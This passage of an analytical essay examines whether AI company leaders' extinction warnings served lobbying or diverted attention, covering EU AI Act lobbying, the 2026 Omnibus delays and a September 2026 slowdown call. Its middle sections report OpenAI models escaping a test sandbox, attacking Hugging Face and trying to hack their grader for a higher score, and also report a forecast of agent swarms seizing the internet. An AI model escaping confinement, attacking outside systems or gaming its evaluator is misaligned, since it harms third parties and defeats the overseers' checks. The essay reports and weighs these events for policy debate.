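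Corporate Europe Observatory makes a more modest claim, that the focus on existential risk gave companies political access and let them look responsible by making voluntary commitments. Altman met heads of government in the spring of 2023 while calling for global regulation, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a voluntary "AI Pact" with a European commissioner. Talk of danger may have made such meetings easier to get and made the companies look more responsible. But ChatGPT's success would have led to many of the same meetings, and Mistral had political access through Cédric O, whom President Macron was known to listen to.

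Meanwhile, groups worried about existential risk pressed for stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute and KIRA, a German non-profit centre on AI risks, wanted binding duties for general-purpose models. KIRA states in the Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2024) that it campaigned to bring these models into a law originally written for narrow systems such as driver assistance. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had earlier proposed red lines for AI that people can no longer understand or control, but the Commission's expert group did not take him seriously. By October 2023 the negotiators were considering extra duties for models that "may not yet be fully understood".

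It is uncertain how much these groups influenced the outcome, and lobbyists of every kind like to claim success. But the groups got closer to what they wanted on the special tier than Google did. If fear of catastrophe affected this part of the law, it probably made the law stricter.

The Parliament had put an opt-out for companies into its June position, so the later fight over foundation models cannot have created the loophole. Critics could still argue that the fight used up time and attention that the high-risk rules needed. The negotiators did agree in principle on the companies' self-assessment in late October, in the middle of that fight.

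The documents therefore support the accusation that AI companies called for regulation in public and resisted it in private, but they contain little evidence that the companies used catastrophe warnings to resist it. The companies' written arguments are about cost, low risk and competitiveness, though they may have argued differently in private conversations with ministers.

### The delays of 2025 and 2026

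The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was due to apply in stages until August 2027, according to the German text of a later amending proposal published by the Bundestag. The proposal was part of a package called the Digital Omnibus and dates from 19 November 2025, according to *Reform der Regulierung für Wettbewerbsfähigkeit und digitale Souveränität* (Koch and Weck, 2026). The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to begin only after it had confirmed that the necessary technical standards existed. Under the proposal, the duties would begin by 2 December 2027 at the latest for high-risk uses such as hiring, instead of August 2026, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products, according to *Die KI-VO im Omnibus* (Schoebel, 2026).

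The Parliament and the Council agreed on 7 May 2026 to loosen and postpone duties for industry and to ban AI applications for making sexualised deepfakes, Koever (2026) reported for netzpolitik.org in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. The Parliament adopted the changes in June. The law firm SZA's summary, *KI-Omnibus* (2026), also lists weaker requirements for staff knowledge of AI and less paperwork for smaller mid-sized companies. Other parts of the Act took effect in early August as planned, according to Bergt's *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

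Rights groups had asked legislators to reject the deal. In *EU*, a joint appeal by Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, they warned that the deal weakened the Act and encouraged further industry lobbying. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) instead considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and criticises the changes as "more cosmetic than real", since they mostly provide more time.

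Supporters of the changes spoke of simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness, themes that also dominate the lobbying. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, describes how Big Tech presented Europe with the choice in its title, and puts five American companies' spending on EU lobbying in 2025 at more than 35 million euros. In the United States, the central argument is the technological race with China, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *KI Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*.

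Beckedahl's complaint about the slogan of cutting red tape fits this record well. He made it in September 2025, two months before the Commission presented its proposal, and asked for "more rules, not fewer". He repeated it in February 2026, while legislators were still negotiating. No comment by him on the version adopted in June is known.

Legislators postponed the duties meant to prevent discrimination in hiring or education, but not those for models with systemic risk, which have applied since August 2025. A critic could cite this in support of the diversion claim, arguing that the law treats speculative dangers as more urgent than documented ones. However, the Commission tied the postponement to missing technical standards, and the new ban on sexualised deepfakes addresses a harm that people already suffer.

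## The 2026 call by AI company leaders to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, the only one of the four who had signed the 2023 pause letter. Searches found no comment by Beckedahl on these calls, but they did not cover his website or newsletter, so the calls can be used only to test his argument, not to show his view of them. They are a better test than the extinction statement because some of the leaders asked for specific measures and some results are already visible.

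### The Hugging Face incident

The calls followed an incident at OpenAI. In July the company was testing how well several of its models could hack, including the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models broke out of a tightly controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing code and AI models, as taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they were trying to get a higher score on the test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

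Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them. He concedes that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He fears a more capable swarm of AI agents that is just as badly aligned with its makers' intentions. He writes that in six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

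In the July attack, one company's product broke into another company's systems. This was a present harm, and Amodei also uses it as evidence of worse to come. His extrapolation from a small breach to the whole internet could prove wrong if defences improve faster than the attackers do. But it is hard to call his warning a distraction from present harms, because it is based on one. In 2023 present harms and predicted catastrophes were easier to separate. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because the models could not yet act coherently in the world and researchers would have learned little from studying them.

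### What each of them asked for

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to The South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026). The posts quoted there don't demand a law or a halt, but in them Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right about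 what they believe, the warnings are sincere, and that makes the companies' conduct harder to defend.

Amodei's essay appeared a few days later, on the weekend of 12 September. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and says explicitly that this does not mean halting training. Besides the July attack, he cites recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. His plan has three steps:

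- **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei calls some forms of this "legally challenging" and says they need government support.
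- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The other three leaders were less specific. Altman had said on a podcast after the July attack that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Hassabis wanted a body to review models before launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Musk wrote on X that Amodei was right. Reinboth points out in *Die seltsamen Warnungen der KI-Bosse, verständlich erklärt* that it was new for all of Amodei's prominent competitors to agree with him.

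### The dispute in Germany

Much of the German commentary was suspicious, including two articles in taz. Schmollack (2026), in *Panikmache der KI-Firmen* ("Scaremongering by the AI Companies"), suspected that the warnings reflected a marketing strategy more than a real danger. Sander (2026), in *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst* ("Yes, AI Will Kill Us All. But Not the Way You Think"), called the prediction of extinction ridiculous and said the real threat was much more immediate. An alternative headline for Sander's article refers to Anthropic's "diversionary tactic" (*Ablenkungsmanöver*).

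There are good reasons to suspect self-interest. The American commentator Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public, while advertising a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. Slowing every company down suits the one in the lead. Amodei promises that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf is nevertheless willing to grant that the concern is genuine. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. That objection is close to Beckedahl's subject because it concerns who holds power over the technology.

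The most careful of the German critics is Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, who co-wrote the group's 2025 position paper. In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* ("Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Natural Event"), a guest commentary on netzpolitik.org, Spielkamp (2026) mocks company leaders for announcing that their products are almost too powerful to control while investors cheer them on. But he does not think the danger is invented. He quotes the American writer Brian Merchant, who asks whether the reports are hype, "doom marketing" or a real cause for concern, and answers yes to all three. Spielkamp also accepts that generative AI's growing autonomy makes it considerably more likely to cause damage.

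Spielkamp's main complaint is about responsibility. He cites Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, who argues that hacking and self-improvement take computing power, money and access rights, which people grant. An AI agent without oversight is therefore a failure of management. Spielkamp writes that nobody would blame nuclear weapons for getting out of control, because people build systems to control them. He notes that the United States has some of the world's harshest laws against hacking and has used them to threaten activists with long prison terms. He thinks Altman and his staff should face the same threat over Hugging Face, which they apparently do not.

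Theresa Züger, the researcher who discussed AI and the common good with Beckedahl in 2023, has a similar view. Bergt (2026) introduces an interview with her, *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger*, by saying that chief executives who talk of humanity's end want to shift responsibility. This charge is more precise than accusing them of marketing. For example, saying "the AI escaped" can help the company that ran the test avoid responsibility.

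Dignum's point needs qualifying. OpenAI gave the models computing power and a task, but it had tried to confine them, and Hugging Face had not given them access. People made the attack possible without intending it, so Spielkamp can hold the company responsible and Amodei can still worry about control. The lack of intent also complicates the call for prison, because criminal laws against hacking usually require intent. Compensation for the victims, or a duty to prove that a test environment is secure, would fit the case better.

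In *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* ("Confusing Warning with Advertising"), Fersen (2026) attacks the marketing theory. The essay appeared in October on the site of the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a circle named after a Social Democratic politician. Fersen accepts that companies advertise superintelligence, as Mark Zuckerberg did in 2025 when he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. But Fersen argues that the industry fights the warning about superintelligence with campaign money and the help of the US government, and that companies would spread the warning as widely as they could if it raised share prices.

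Fersen then looks at who makes the marketing argument in the United States. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that many of those who warn are "paid to be doomers". In October 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation, after the company backed a Californian transparency law. Fersen concludes that Germans who dismiss the warning as company advertising unintentionally repeat the argument of people who want AI to advance without restraint.

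This is a fair warning about political effects, but it does not refute the critics, because Andreessen's approval doesn't make their argument false. Spielkamp also wants more accountability, which is the opposite of what Andreessen wants. By October the industry was no longer united against the warning of catastrophe, because the heads of four leading companies had just endorsed it. Fersen has a stronger case with the scientists who have nothing to sell. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and the public consents.

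Some German researchers saw no need to choose between the two sides. The Science Media Center, which collects expert comments for journalists, asked nine of them about the proposed slowdown. According to its summary, *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), the researchers favour regulation and independent evaluation and consider the risks real but hard to measure.

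### What the companies got

On 29 September, just over two weeks after Amodei's essay, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose commitments are voluntary. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

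The table compares Amodei's three requests with the position in early December.

| Request | What followed |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at every leading company, required by governments | Anthropic has begun working with them; the Accord encourages similar steps but does not require them |
| Agreed limits on the pace of progress, with government support | A lawsuit over the alleged agreement; Amodei now asks for limits in law |
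| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

On 18 September, within a week of the essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to allow talks on safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit does not prove that the companies agreed on anything, but it identifies a possible gain that critics of the warnings rarely mention. Companies that slow down together can spend less on outdoing one another, while their customers wait longer for better products.

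The Accord is the most useful evidence for the regulatory-strategy claim. Company leaders warned of catastrophe, and within weeks they had a set of voluntary promises instead of a law. A critic who had predicted in August that the warnings would lead to self-regulation would have been right. But the government already preferred this outcome, which weakens this evidence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the administration publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the American agency that approves medicines. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that a Treasury representative said "We can't pause" in September, a few days before Amodei's essay, because China would not.

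Amodei also kept asking for more rules after the Accord. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that used fear only to obtain voluntary rules would have little reason to ask for legislation once it had them. Such legislation could still favour Anthropic, which already meets some of the proposed requirements, over smaller rivals that would have to pay for compliance. The text of a bill would help show whether it would, especially by specifying whether its duties apply only to the largest developers, but Amodei offers only an early outline.

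Fear of AI has already hurt Anthropic. In June, before any of the September warnings, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Axios attributes the intervention to worries about cyberattacks. Warnings about dangerous models make such interventions easier to justify, and it would be odd for a company to seek that result.

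Other parts of the industry fit the critics' description better. n-tv's *Hinter den Gefahren einer Superintelligenz steckt eine totalitäre Ideologie* (2026) ("A Totalitarian Ideology Lies behind the Dangers of a Superintelligence") reports that AI companies reject state regulation despite their apocalyptic warnings. This is not true of Amodei, but Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September, "We don't need any new laws." OpenAI has people on both sides. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped found a campaign network in 2025 with 100 million dollars for AI-friendly candidates, while its chief executive endorsed a slowdown in 2026.

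Opponents of regulation treat the warnings as a threat, which is evidence against the idea that warnings generally protect companies from rules. Large firms could still want rules that keep out smaller ones. If they do, Andreessen's hostility is to be expected, because his firm invests in start-ups.

### Where the attention went

The evidence on diversion is thinner, because nobody appears to have measured press coverage before and after September. Spielkamp gives one small example. Dignum, a specialist in responsible AI, complained that she was spending a great deal of time every day answering journalists who wanted to know when AI would take control.

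The warnings also gave critics of corporate power an audience. A week after Amodei's essay, taz ran an interview with Züger on AI for the common good that took the warnings as its starting point. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator exists, which goes much further than anything Amodei had asked for. Sanders has long campaigned against concentrated wealth, and the fear of superintelligence gave him a new reason to demand control over the companies.

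The attack on Hugging Face, which Spielkamp asks about, is the best candidate for a neglected present harm. In his essay, Amodei uses the attack to argue about what AI might do next year, but he says little about what OpenAI owes the companies its models attacked this year. Diversion would be a convincing explanation if prosecutors or legislators had dropped Spielkamp's question to deal with superintelligence, but there is no sign that they did. The lack of intent may be enough to explain why there appears to be no criminal case.
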